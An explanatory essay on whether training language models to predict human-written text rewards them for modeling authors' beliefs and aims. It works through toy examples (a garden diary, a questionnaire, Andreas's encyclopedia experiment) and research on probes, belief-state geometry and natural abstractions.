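# Predicting human-written text as a task that requires modeling the authors

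## What does it mean to model the author of a text?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as models of this kind, trained on very large collections of text, most of it from the web and nearly all of it written by people. Those people had opinions and purposes, and they were sometimes wrong. Some researchers argue that a model cannot predict such text well unless it carries information about the people who wrote it, as well as about the things they were describing. Many human concepts, such as "weed", depend on what people want. If these researchers are right, a model that learns about the world from human writing might absorb those concepts as part of its picture of the world, or it might keep them apart from the facts.

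### Predicting the next word

The training task is next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the procedure in their widely used textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. At each position, the network receives the true text up to that point and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights so that it would have given a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer at each position is the next token in the text.

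Suppose a garden diary reads: "The dandelions are back all over the lawn. Tomorrow I will fetch the". A model might assign a probability of 1/2 to "spade" and 1/8 to "basket", and spread the rest over other words. If the diary continues with "spade", the model's surprise is −log₂(1/2), or 1 bit. If it continues with "basket", the surprise is −log₂(1/8), or 3 bits. Prediction loss is the average of this quantity over all the tokens of a text, and lower is better:

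loss = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), for a text of T tokens.

Whether the word is "spade" or "basket" depends on the diary writer's attitude to dandelions. A gardener who wants an even lawn digs them out, while somebody who eats the leaves picks them. The writer's attitude is a latent variable, which means that it shapes the text but is not written in it. The text does contain clues, such as "back all over the lawn", which reads more like a complaint than a welcome.

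The network turns its input into probabilities through a series of layers, each of which computes long lists of numbers called activations, the network's internal representations. An author model is the part of these representations that carries information about the writer's beliefs, aims, skill or perspective and affects the predictions. A world model is the part that carries information about the things the text describes (that dandelions have deep roots, that spades dig) and affects the predictions. Researchers need one tool to test whether a representation carries such information and another to test whether it affects the predictions.

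To test whether a model's activations contain the information, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the activations. For example, they could collect activations from several thousand garden diaries, train the classifier to distinguish lawn-keepers from foragers, and test it on diaries it had not seen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that high accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model depends on it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, and recommends using probes only as a source of hypotheses.

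A probe can also pick up the wrong property. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers in 2023 to detect from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and that Levinstein and Herrmann later showed such classifiers fail on changes as simple as negating the statement. Similarly, a probe for lawn-keepers might only detect the word "lawn".

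Steering tests the other half of the definitions, which is whether a direction in the activations affects prediction. The researcher changes the activations along a chosen direction and watches the output. One way is to subtract the average activations for the lawn-keepers' diaries from the average for the foragers' diaries, then add the difference to the activations for a new text. If this makes "basket" more probable, the direction affects prediction.

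*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) reports that Li, Nye and Andreas successfully probed and edited the world models inside language models. They ran the language models on text adventures and simple laboratory protocols. Linear probes recovered the described objects' properties and relations with up to 97 percent accuracy, even where the text only implied them. When the researchers edited the activations for a beaker to match those of an empty one, the language models never generated an instruction to pour it out.

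### From the world to the page

A text is the result of a chain of events that begins in the world. In the garden example, the chain starts with the plants growing there. The writer sees some of them, perhaps yellow flowers through the kitchen window, and comes to believe they are dandelions. This belief may be false, since several other plants look much like dandelions. The writer also wants something, and the belief and the desire together lead to an intention to write something, which leads to the words.

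Andreas writes the later links of this chain as a random process, with terms borrowed from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of agency:

1. Draw a writer with beliefs B and desires D from a population, with probability p(B, D).
2. The writer forms a communicative intention I, with probability p(I | B, D).
3. The writer puts the intention into words U, with probability p(U | I).

A model in training is trained only on U and has no direct access to B, D or I, although writers sometimes report them. It has to match the distribution p(U), which sums over all the beliefs, desires and intentions that could have produced the same words. The state of the world enters these three steps only through B, so a sincere writer's mistaken belief affects the text in the same way as a correct one.

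Andreas grants that this is a simplification. Moods shape text too, some text has no communicative intention behind it, and automated processes generated some of the web. The population in step 1 is also limited to people whose writing remains in the training data, and they don't represent humanity as a whole. Jurafsky and Martin note that authors from the United States and other developed countries produced a disproportionate share of training data. C4, a filtered web corpus of 156 billion tokens, seems to consist largely of patents, Wikipedia and news sites. Filtering shifts the population further, because the classifiers that developers use to remove toxic text mistakenly flag harmless writing in minority dialects such as African American English.

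### Three strengths of author modeling

In its weakest sense, "modeling the author" means tracking surface traits such as spelling. A text that has "colour" in its first line will probably have "favourite", not "favorite", in its tenth, and a model can predict this from correlations among words, without any information about what the writer thinks. Tracking surface traits can do harm. Jurafsky and Martin cite a 2024 finding by Hofmann and colleagues that language models were likely to discriminate against people merely because they used dialects such as African American English.

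In a stronger sense, modeling the author means tracking the author's beliefs and desires as latent variables. Andreas defines these without appealing to consciousness. A belief is a component of an agent's state that has high mutual information with what the agent has observed, so learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. A desire is independent of the observations but has high mutual information with what the agent does. After a closer look, the diarist might stop believing that the yellow flowers are dandelions, but she would still want an even lawn, and that desire shows in what she does on Saturday. A model that tracked beliefs and desires could use them where correlations among words aren't enough, for instance to predict how a diarist who complained about dandelions in April will describe a neighbor's wildflower meadow in June.

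In the strongest sense, modeling an author means reproducing their reasoning step by step. Suppose the diarist works out how much grass seed to buy by measuring the lawn, subtracting the path and multiplying by the rate on the packet. To predict the figure after "so I need", a model could run the same steps in the same order. It could also reach the figure by another method, or represent only that she is careful with sums and spread its probabilities over plausible amounts. Only the first method reproduces her reasoning, and a correct prediction does not by itself show which method the model used. Andreas points out that standard planning algorithms often involve branching search of unbounded length, which a network of fixed depth cannot in general approximate. Generating the intermediate steps as text loosens that limit, but it takes up space that could otherwise hold information about the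 writer.

None of these senses requires the model to agree with anybody. A historian of medicine who predicts that a physician of 1700 will bleed a feverish patient represents a belief about the body without holding it. Andreas gives an example from GPT-3, an OpenAI model. In a story about a bowling ball and a leaf dropped in a vacuum chamber, the model had Pat, a physicist, predict that the two would fall at the same rate. When Andreas changed the prompt so that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, then added that this was incorrect. Pat is a character, not the author, and the example shows outputs, not activations, but the distinction between representing a belief and holding it also applies when a model represents an author's beliefs in its activations.

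Andreas makes a stronger claim about a model trained on text from people with incompatible beliefs. He argues that there is no reason to expect such a model as a whole to hold a belief about any given proposition. The beliefs belong to the individual writers it is predicting at the moment. This is most plausible for a base model, which developers have trained only to predict text. It is less clearly right once they have trained the model further to speak as a single persona, a helpful assistant, whose answers are supposed to be consistent across conversations.

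### Concepts that depend on what people want

The boundary of a human-interest concept depends on what people need, want or value. "Weed" is one such concept. A dandelion has the same leaves, roots and genes in a lawn as in a salad bed, but it is a weed only where somebody does not want it. By contrast, someone with no interest in human welfare could still sort whole numbers into primes and non-primes, and an electron has the same mass and charge whoever measures it.

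An entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, defines nearly the same thing under the title *value laden*: a category that an agent could not reliably apply without a lot of complicated information about human goals. One of its examples is "poison". Two toxicologists can agree on what every dose of vodka does to the liver and still disagree about whether vodka is a poison, because they disagree about how bad a poison's effects have to be. Another example is the side effects of a cancer cure. A 5 percent rise in thyroid-stimulating hormone probably matters to nobody, but a 5 percent rise in serotonin might change the patient's emotional state, which people would call important. Blood chemistry alone does not determine which change matters. The evaluation is more obvious in "cruel", since calling a slug trap cruel both describes what it does to slugs and condemns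 it. Philosophers call such concepts thick.

The entry concludes from such cases that an AI could become excellent at biology and still get "poison" wrong, since no amount of biological data contains the goals that determine what counts as poison. That reasoning applies to a learner that studies substances, but a learner that reads what people write can pick up the ordinary boundary from the many sentences in which people call things poisonous or decline to. Unusual cases are harder, such as the entry's example of a cryonically suspended brain, which on many measures resembles a rock more than a living person, but which people might still want an AI to treat as a person.

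Many concepts fall between "electron" and "weed". *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on what concepts an advanced AI would form, discusses the chess pawn. No one would think to form this concept except to play the game, but once the rules are set, whether a given piece is a pawn does not depend on anyone's preferences.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis also concerns how far human concepts depend on human interests. It is the conjecture that many different learners will form the same high-level concepts because the structure of the world favors them. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he divides it into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything relevant to events far away from the system. For a box of gas, the summary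 is the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume, since chaotic collisions destroy all other information. For a gear, it is the angle of rotation. The second claim, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of learners arrive at approximately the same summaries.

A later, more mathematical version, *Natural Latents* (2025), looks for conditions under which one agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's. Roughly, a natural latent is a variable that accounts for all the information the parts of a system give about one another, and that an observer could also work out from any one part. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a box is approximately a natural latent. An observer can estimate it from either half of the box, and once the temperature is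 known, the molecules on the left give no further information about those on the right.

In the discussion of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth agrees that values influence which concepts a mind uses. For example, an alien who cared about nothing on the Earth's surface would probably have no concept of a tree. But he expects the available concepts to form a discrete set that does not depend on anybody's values, so that a mind either uses "tree" or does not, and never uses a slightly different concept instead. One commenter found this more believable for "trees" than for "justice", which probably depends on human social instincts and their evolutionary history. "Weed" and "cruel" look more like "justice" in this respect.

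Language models are not human and use human concepts fluently, but they are an imperfect test of whether those concepts reflect natural clusters, because people wrote their training text. Another commenter observed that learning English-language concepts helps a learner predict the English captions in its data. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* raises the possibility that learning a human language consists partly of learning the concepts that come with it. A model may therefore have acquired "tree" because trees form a natural cluster or because English has a word for them, and its fluency does not show which. Agreement between two language models is also weak evidence, since both learned from human text.

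Wentworth accepts that an otherwise unnatural concept can become natural if influential agents act on it. People spray weeds, dig them up and pass laws against them, so even an observer that had never read any text might need a concept like "weed" to predict where plants will survive.

### Unavoidable part or separable layer

Any model that predicts gardening text well will carry some information about weeds, which are plants people don't want. It is an open question whether the model's information about what people want is separable from its information about plants, meaning that a researcher can read out and change each independently of the other. Human interests may be an unavoidable part of the world model, in which case the activations that carry facts about plants also carry what people want from plants, and nobody can change one without disturbing the other. Alternatively, the model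 may represent botany and what various people like separately, and combine the two whenever a text calls for the word "weed".

Steering could in principle distinguish the two. A researcher could steer a model toward the text of people who welcome dandelions, then check whether its predictions about roots, seeds and flowering months change. If they don't, that is evidence for a separable layer, and if they do, it is evidence against one. The answer could differ by concept, and there may well be a separable layer for "weed" but not for "cruel".

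The argument so far concerns training on text that people wrote, but current systems are also trained in other ways. Jurafsky and Martin describe two later stages. In instruction tuning, the model learns to predict good responses to requests. In preference alignment, reinforcement learning or a similar method rewards the model for continuations that human judges preferred. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and they train on text that other models generated, in which case the "writer" is itself a predictor of earlier writers. An experiment on a base model therefore bears on the argument more directly than the same experiment on an assistant, which has also been trained directly on what people prefer.

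## Why does better prediction reward working out who is writing?

The argument that prediction rewards author modeling has four premises. First, texts differ by writer, so two people who have written the same words so far might well continue differently. Second, those words are evidence about what kind of person is writing. Third, a predictor that uses this evidence has a lower loss than one that ignores it. Fourth, training favors whatever lowers the loss. If all four hold, training will tend to produce a model whose predictions depend on who seems to be writing.

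### From different writers to a lower loss

Writers clearly differ, and their words reveal who they are, but working out who is writing doesn't always improve prediction. Almost everyone who has written "the United States of" continues in the same way, so it makes no difference who the writer is. And if somebody cut a thousand diaries into sentences and shuffled them, one sentence would not help identify the author of the next. An encyclopedia article that forty people have edited falls between an intact diary and the shuffled sentences.

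The claim about loss follows from probability theory. Sort the writers into kinds, and call a kind w. The probability of the next token is then a mixture:

p(next | context) = Σ_w p(w | context) × p(next | context, w)

Here p(w | context) is the probability that the writer is of kind w, given the text so far, and p(next | context, w) is the probability that a writer of that kind would continue with a given token. By Bayes's rule, p(w | context) is proportional to the share of texts by such writers, multiplied by the probability that one of them would have produced the text so far. In the garden diary, suppose that after the complaint about dandelions the writer has a 0.8 probability of being a lawn-keeper and a 0.2 probability of being a forager. If lawn-keepers continue with "spade" 60 percent of the time and foragers 10 percent, the probability of "spade" is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5.

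The formula is an identity, not a procedure. It holds for the true probabilities however the writers are grouped, and it would also hold if the text were grouped by topic or website. A network can produce the right probabilities without computing a sum over writers.

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, show why a model with the lowest possible loss has to match these probabilities. The expected loss over a text is the sum of the expected losses at each position. The minimum at each position is the average surprise that remains when a model predicts with the true probabilities. A model reaches that minimum only if its probabilities equal the true ones, so a model that doesn't use evidence about the writer stays above the minimum wherever that evidence affects which word is likely to come next. This holds for any network architecture.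 Riechers and colleagues conclude that a well-trained model's loss must generally fall as it gets further into a text, because the context reduces the uncertainty about where the text came from. They list uncertainty about the language, the genre, the author and the author's attitude.

The premise about training is the weakest of the four. The mathematics describes the lowest possible loss, but training may not reach it. Andreas points out that a language model has to discover the writer's state without ever seeing it labeled. He adds that decades of work on learning grammars from unlabeled text show how easily such learning converges on the wrong hidden variables. In that field, a few dozen labeled examples improved the results dramatically. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether ordinary training teaches a model to infer the writer's state.

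### A questionnaire with two kinds of writer

The size of the reward is easiest to see in a simple example. Suppose each training text is one person's answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. Half of the writers answer "yes" to each question with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.1. The texts have no labels showing which group the writer belongs to.

A predictor that ignores the writer can only use the overall frequencies. Half of all answers are "yes", so it assigns "yes" a probability of 1/2 each time, and its loss stays at 1 bit per answer however long the questionnaire is.

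A predictor that infers the writer also has an expected surprise of 1 bit on the first answer. If that answer is "yes", the writer is yes-prone with probability 0.9, by Bayes's rule, so the probability of another "yes" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The expected surprise on the second answer is then 0.68 bits. By symmetry, it is the same if the first answer is "no".

The first two answers agree with probability 0.82, which raises the probability of a third answer of the same sort to 0.89 and lowers its expected surprise to 0.50 bits. They disagree with probability 0.18, which returns the expected surprise to its starting value of 1 bit. The average for the third answer is 0.82 × 0.50 + 0.18 × 1, or about 0.59 bits. As answers accumulate, the expected surprise falls toward 0.47 bits, the amount that remains even when the writer's kind is given, because no writer is perfectly consistent.

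| Answer | Expected loss, ignoring the writer | Expected loss, inferring the writer | Expected loss, knowing the writer's kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Having to infer the writer's kind makes prediction only slightly worse. The mixture gives any series of answers at least half the probability that the writer's true kind gives it, because that kind has a weight of one half. Halving a probability adds 1 bit of surprise. So over a questionnaire of any length, the predictor that infers the kind accumulates at most 1 bit more surprise than one that knew it from the start. Over a hundred answers, the expected totals are 100 bits for the predictor that ignores the writer, about 48 for the one that infers the kind, and about 47 for the one that knows it. By the same reasoning, having to infer a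 kind that makes up one writer in a thousand adds at most about 10 bits, which is little when spread over a long text.

Riechers and colleagues generalize this calculation. For a source whose statistics do not change over time, the total extra loss equals the information that the past carries about the future. In the questionnaire this is 1 bit in the long run, because the earlier answers help predict the later ones only by revealing which of two equally common kinds of writer is answering.

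Real people come in more than two kinds, and Riechers and colleagues also studied what happens with many kinds. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences of coin flips, each produced by a single coin drawn from a bag of coins with different biases. As the number of coins grows, the extra loss at position ℓ approaches 1/(2ℓ) in natural units (about 0.72/ℓ bits), so doubling the amount of text halves the extra loss. The total over a text no longer has a ceiling, but it grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. If writers' traits vary by degrees, a model can therefore keep refining its estimate of the writer, with diminishing returns.

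Inferring who is writing improves prediction on average over the training data, but it can make prediction worse for some writers. Suppose that someone who says "yes" exactly half the time fills in a questionnaire, and that nobody like her was in the training data. After one answer, the predictor that infers the writer assigns a probability of 0.82 to her repeating it, so its expected loss on her next answer is 1.38 bits. This loss rises toward 1.74 bits as the predictor becomes confident, sometimes that she is one kind of writer and sometimes that she is the other. The predictor that ignores the writer stays at 1 bit. The coin experiments show a milder form of this effect. When the bag included a fair coin, the loss on its flips rose at first, because the first flips suggested a biased coin, and fell once the sequence was long enough.

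### Is a tally an author model?

The predictor that infers the writer needs almost no machinery. Each "yes" multiplies the odds in favor of a yes-prone writer by 9, and each "no" divides them by 9. If d is the number of "yes" answers minus the number of "no" answers, the odds are 9ᵈ to 1, and the probability that the next answer is "yes" is

0.1 + 0.8 × 9ᵈ / (1 + 9ᵈ).

A running tally of d is therefore all that the predictor has to keep. The order of the answers doesn't matter, and neither does the length of the questionnaire. (With many kinds of writer, as in the bag of coins, it would have to keep both counts.)

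The tally carries information about the writer and affects the predictions, so it is an author model as defined earlier. A probe could read the writer's probable kind from it, and if a researcher changed d from 3 to −3, the predictions would switch from those for a yes-prone writer to those for a no-prone one. But it is a very simple author model, since it contains no reasons for saying "yes" and an engineer could have built it as a word counter without considering writers.

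What the tally represents also depends on facts that are not on the page. Suppose that all the writers are equally honest and well informed, but that half of the questionnaires consist mostly of true statements and the other half mostly of false ones. The answers could have the same probabilities as before, and the same tally would be the best predictor, but it would now carry information about the statements, making it part of a world model. In another variation, there is only one kind of writer, who tosses a coin for her first answer and then leans toward whichever answer she has given more often, with the probabilities in the formula above. Her questionnaires are statistically indistinguishable from the original ones. A model that achieves low loss on the answers alone must track the tally, but its low loss does not show what the tally represents. To tell an opinionated writer from a sheet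 of true statements, the model needs other evidence, such as the wording of the questions or other people's answers to them.

### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

Andreas tested whether a trained network infers who the author is in a toy world only slightly more complex than the questionnaire. He imagined an encyclopedia whose authors disagree about the facts. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, despite the contradictions. The three types are equally common. Each article has a single author, who lists propositions chosen at random from those he or she believes.

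He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained an LSTM on them. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a list of numbers, here 512, forward from each token to the next. The articles had markers for the start and end but no label identifying the author.

When Andreas generated new articles from the trained network, 31 percent were consistent with an A-type author and 33 percent with a B-type author. The other 36 percent could only have come from an O-type author. The articles contradicted one another, as those in the training data did, but most were each coherent on their own. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the author type of new articles with 98 percent accuracy.

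That figure may be close to the best possible. Andreas specifies only that the two sets of propositions differ. Suppose they are equally large and do not overlap, and each proposition is one token. An O-type author would then have a 1 in 16 chance of starting with five propositions from the same set, and nobody could tell such an opening from an A-type or B-type author's. Even a perfect reader would therefore be right only about 98 percent of the time. Recognizing an A-type or B-type author would reduce the uncertainty about each further proposition by one bit, because it rules out half of the candidates.

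To test whether the information affected the output, Andreas set the network's initial state to its average state over A-type articles and had it generate text. It produced A-type propositions in 89 percent of samples and O-type propositions in the rest. This control was good but imperfect, and he had not trained the network to be controllable.

Andreas uses the experiment to introduce two claims about real language models. The first is that, while predicting the next word, they sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and of other people mentioned in it. The second is that these representations have the same causal relation to the model's output as a person's state of mind has to what they write. In the encyclopedia experiment, the probe bears on the first claim and the altered initial state bears on the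 second. He and others have collected separate evidence from models trained on real text.

He uses the belief-desire-intention model to describe what can be inferred about a writer. The three steps from writer to words described earlier are part of a loop, in which a person acts, observes how her action changed the world, and updates her beliefs. Writing is one of these actions, and its purpose is to give other people information that will lead them to act as the writer wants. The encyclopedia involves little of this, because its authors only want to list their beliefs.

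One of Andreas's examples shows why beliefs matter for prediction outside toy worlds. In it, a text begins by claiming that something is the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes rutabagas are sentient, so a model can't rely on looking up a common continuation. To continue the text plausibly, it has to predict what else a person with that belief would probably believe.

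Andreas also notes that a person has her beliefs before she writes, whereas a model generating text starts without a commitment to any beliefs, and each token it generates adds information about the supposed author. In the questionnaire, the predictor's first answer is a coin toss. If it comes out "yes", the tally moves to 1 and a second "yes" becomes likely. After a few more answers, the questionnaire reads as though a writer who tends to answer "yes" had filled it in from the start. The finished texts have the same statistics as those of real writers, even though no writer existed when the first answer was chosen at random.

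### A sufficient summary of the past

The tally is a sufficient summary. It is much shorter than the list of answers, and a predictor that has it would predict no better with the full list. Riechers and colleagues generalize this by defining two pasts as equivalent if they give the same probabilities to every possible future, however long. A predictor can discard everything about the past except which class of equivalent pasts it belongs to, but discarding any more will increase its loss in some cases.

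Training on next-token prediction alone rewards a model for preserving information about the writer, even through stretches of text where that information doesn't affect the predictions. Suppose the seventh item on the questionnaire tells everyone to toss a coin and write "yes" for heads. Both kinds of writer are now equally likely to write "yes", so the probabilities for item seven don't reflect the tally. A predictor that kept only those probabilities would have to restart the tally at item eight.

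Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such summaries in trained transformers. They used artificial sources that move at random among a few hidden states and emit a token at each move. The ideal summary for such a source is a belief state, which is the predictor's probability for each hidden state given the tokens so far. The term does not refer to what a writer believes.

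One of their sources has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. A belief state is therefore three probabilities that add up to 1, which one can plot as a point in a triangle. Each new letter moves the point, and the points that an ideal observer could reach form an intricate fractal. The researchers trained a transformer on the letters alone, then found a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final layer to the triangle that reproduced the fractal. The map still worked when they fitted it on 20 percent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they fitted the map to shuffled pairs of inputs and belief states, it mapped every input to the center of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artifact of the fitting.

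Another source emits two random bits and then a third bit that depends on whether the two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit, like the tallies at the coin-toss item. The transformer kept these states separate, though it would have merged them if it kept only what it needed to predict the next token. The distances between its internal representations closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but poorly matched the distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The belief states showed up only in all the layers taken together, not in any single layer.

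In one passage, Shai and colleagues apply the idea to people, suggesting that different users in the training data are like separate sources and that a model has to work out from the context both which source it is reading and what state that source is in. Their experiments do not include anything like this. The sources had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, the full set of probabilities would be too large to fit into a transformer's activations, so a real model would have to compress it. It is also less clear that a transformer needs a stored summary, because, unlike an LSTM, it can look back at earlier tokens.

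They had shown that the belief states existed, but had not tested whether the network used them to update as Bayes's rule requires. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) tested this on a task very close to the questionnaire. A hidden cause takes one of two values, and each of two visible effects matches it with a fixed probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. As with the tally, two effects that agree should double the evidence, measured in log-odds, and two that disagree should cancel out. The researchers trained 45 tiny transformers and worked out how they did the task. One direction in the activations encoded which value the evidence favored, but not how strongly. A later normalization step scaled this signal up according to the number of effects observed, so that the two steps together approximate a tally.

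When Mohammadpour and Franke pushed the activations along this direction, the predictions for the cause and the effect not yet shown moved together, in the proportion given by Bayes's rule. The networks also handled a case that the researchers had left out of training in one of the contexts, although they underestimated the combined evidence there. But the cause in this task often appears as a token that the network has to predict, so training directly corrects guesses about it. Guesses about a writer's opinions usually get no such correction. Like the questionnaire, the data also do not determine exactly what causal role the hidden variable plays.

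For models trained on natural text, there is still little evidence of this kind. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search that found only one group of internal features for which both prediction and intervention supported a belief-state interpretation, and it presents the findings as preliminary. Features that merely cover different ranges of some property of the context can form the same triangular shapes.

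### Beliefs and aims in a single summary

A sufficient summary has to contain everything about the writer that affects the rest of the text, but it doesn't have to separate what the writer believes from what the writer wants. For example, suppose the questionnaire asks about a series of government proposals. Each writer either approves of most of them or disapproves of most of them, and wants either to inform the pollster or to mislead him. All four combinations are equally common. Sincere supporters and misleading opponents answer "yes" with probability 0.9, and sincere opponents and misleading supporters with probability 0.1.

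The tally is still the ideal summary. After nineteen "yes" answers out of twenty, the writer is almost certainly either a sincere supporter or a misleading opponent. But the probability that she supports the proposals is still 1/2, and so is the probability that she is sincere, because the tally contains information only about how her opinion and her aim combine. A model that estimated the two separately, with no record of how they go together, would have 1/2 for each and would predict her answers no better than a model that ignored her.

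More varied text could change this. If the training data also included the writers' private letters, in which nobody has a reason to mislead, a model would predict better by estimating opinions separately and using that estimate for both the letters and the other text. So whether prediction rewards separating beliefs from aims depends on whether the data contain situations in which one varies without the other. Researchers disagree about how much of the writer's mind training on real text rewards a model for representing.

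In general, a model can keep separate summaries of several hidden factors without losing accuracy if the factors are independent of one another given the tokens observed so far (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026, *Transformers learn factored representations*). The writer's opinion and aim in the example are far from independent, since after a run of "yes" answers each determines the other.

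In their experiments, each token encoded the outputs of five independent sources, and nothing in the data marked the sources as separate. A joint summary would have needed 242 dimensions, while separate summaries needed only 10 in total. By the end of training, the transformer used about 11, with the sources in nearly perpendicular directions. The researchers then replaced some of the tokens with random ones, which makes the sources dependent and separate summaries lossy. The networks still used about 10 dimensions early in training, and when there was a lot of noise they used more later. Transformers therefore seem to tend to divide a summary into parts, even when this loses some accuracy. That makes it more plausible that they would separate beliefs from aims where the data allow it, but the parts they find are those that are close to independent in the data, which may not be the parts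 a psychologist would name.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) come closer to the case of a writer in a world by training small transformers on the record of two artificial agents that respond to each other's outputs. The transformers represented the two agents' states in separate subspaces. When the researchers replaced the representation of one agent's state with one from a different history, the predictions moved about 98 percent of the way to the correct ones for the altered state, although this did not work for every pair of agents tested.

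The clean separation depended on seeing both agents' outputs. When the researchers hid one agent's outputs, the ideal summary in their example grew from 8 dimensions to about 22, because the two agents' states were no longer independent given what remained visible. The trained networks' representations also grew. Ordinary writing is closer to the hidden case, since the diary contains what the gardener wrote about the yellow flowers but not the flowers themselves. Nobody has shown that the result carries over from these small artificial systems, but if it does, it would be harder for a model trained on text alone to separate the writer's state from the garden's.

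Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any two parallel streams of tokens, whatever produced them, can be described as two agents responding to each other. A process may have several such descriptions, and which one a transformer will favor is an open question. So even if a description in terms of agents fits the data perfectly, that is not evidence that agents produced the data, or that a model trained on the data divides the process into agents in the same way.

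## How much of the writer's mind does prediction require?

The sources in those experiments had only a few hidden states, whereas a person has far more beliefs, aims and habits than any model could track. In principle, a predictor could improve by modeling each one that affects the text. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting human text is therefore harder than writing it. (GPTs are OpenAI's family of language models.) He was arguing against the view that a model trained on human text can never become more capable than the people who wrote it.

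### Why prediction can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky supposes that somewhere on the internet there is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever wrote the list could choose the primes first and multiply them, which is easy even for long numbers. A predictor sees the product first and has to factor it. If the primes are several hundred digits long, no known method can do that in a reasonable time on today's computers.

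He makes the same point with hashes. A hash function turns a text into a short string of characters, and reversing it is practically impossible. Anyone can compute the hash of a password and write down the hash followed by the password, but predicting the password from the hash would require breaking the hash function.

So predicting a text can require more ability than its writer had. But the difficulty here comes from the mathematics and the order of the items on the page, and has little to do with the writer's mind. If each line began with the primes, predicting the rest would only take multiplication. Tom Shlomi, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, notes that texts often describe an outcome before the events that led to it, so this kind of difficulty also occurs outside contrived lists.

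Yudkowsky's other examples do involve the writer's mind. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistakes a particular person will make requires detailed knowledge of her. An actress with that knowledge could play her, mistakes included, without being prone to them herself. Authors also spend hours or days on a text, while GPT-4 has to predict each word in a fixed number of steps, which Yudkowsky loosely puts at 200.

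In his last example, a woman asked to make up random words says three nonsense words and then "mongo". He imagines a mind that has read her entire social media history and assigns "mongo" a probability of 20 percent. He argues that modeling the speaker in that much detail is harder than saying the word, though he doesn't claim that GPTs can do it. He concludes that it would be surprising if models trained on such a task ended up thinking the way humans do.

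*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds the example of a physics professor who thinks silently about a student's question before answering. According to the page, a model has to predict her silent thoughts about physics to predict her answer. This conflates knowing the physics with knowing her thoughts. If the professor is right, a model that could work out the physics by its own method would predict the substance of her answer without any information about her thoughts. Her mind matters to the prediction where it affects the answer in ways the physics doesn't determine, for instance if she holds an outdated view or simplifies the answer for a beginner.

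### Sutskever's claim about the process behind text

Yudkowsky credits Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, with the remark that learning to predict text is learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow. He gives no reference, but Sutskever had made the same point about three weeks earlier in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he calls text "a projection of the world". He says that a network that predicts text accurately learns a representation of the process that produced it, which includes people's hopes, dreams and motivations. He adds that the resolution of this representation increases with the accuracy of the prediction.

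In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month, Sutskever went further and said that people's thoughts, feelings and ideas could all be deduced from next-token prediction. This is too strong, because predictive accuracy can't separate two states of mind that lead to the same words, as with the sincere supporters and misleading opponents who answered the pollster. Accurate prediction of familiar text also doesn't guarantee that a model has captured the process well enough to handle unfamiliar cases. In another interview with Patel, in November 2025, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

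### In order to predict, or by way of predicting

Replying to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that GPTs are predictors and that, in the limit, they would think in ways very unlike humans. But he asks how a model does its most useful thinking, which the training task does not determine. The model may work something out by its own methods and use the result to predict what a human would say. Or it may do that thinking by predicting what a human would say, having learned to copy the steps people take when they reason. Those steps would lead it to correct conclusions for the same reasons they lead people there.

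Christiano suggests a way to test how much a model relies on imitating human reasoning. The model first predicts directly how a news story will turn out. It then predicts the words of a person thinking through the same question step by step, and that person's conclusion serves as a second forecast. If the second forecast is better, a significant part of the model's ability comes from imitating human reasoning. He expects a mixed result. Models have a lot of tacit knowledge about news stories that humans lack, which helps the direct forecast, but he thinks imitating human steps is generally more useful for economically important tasks.

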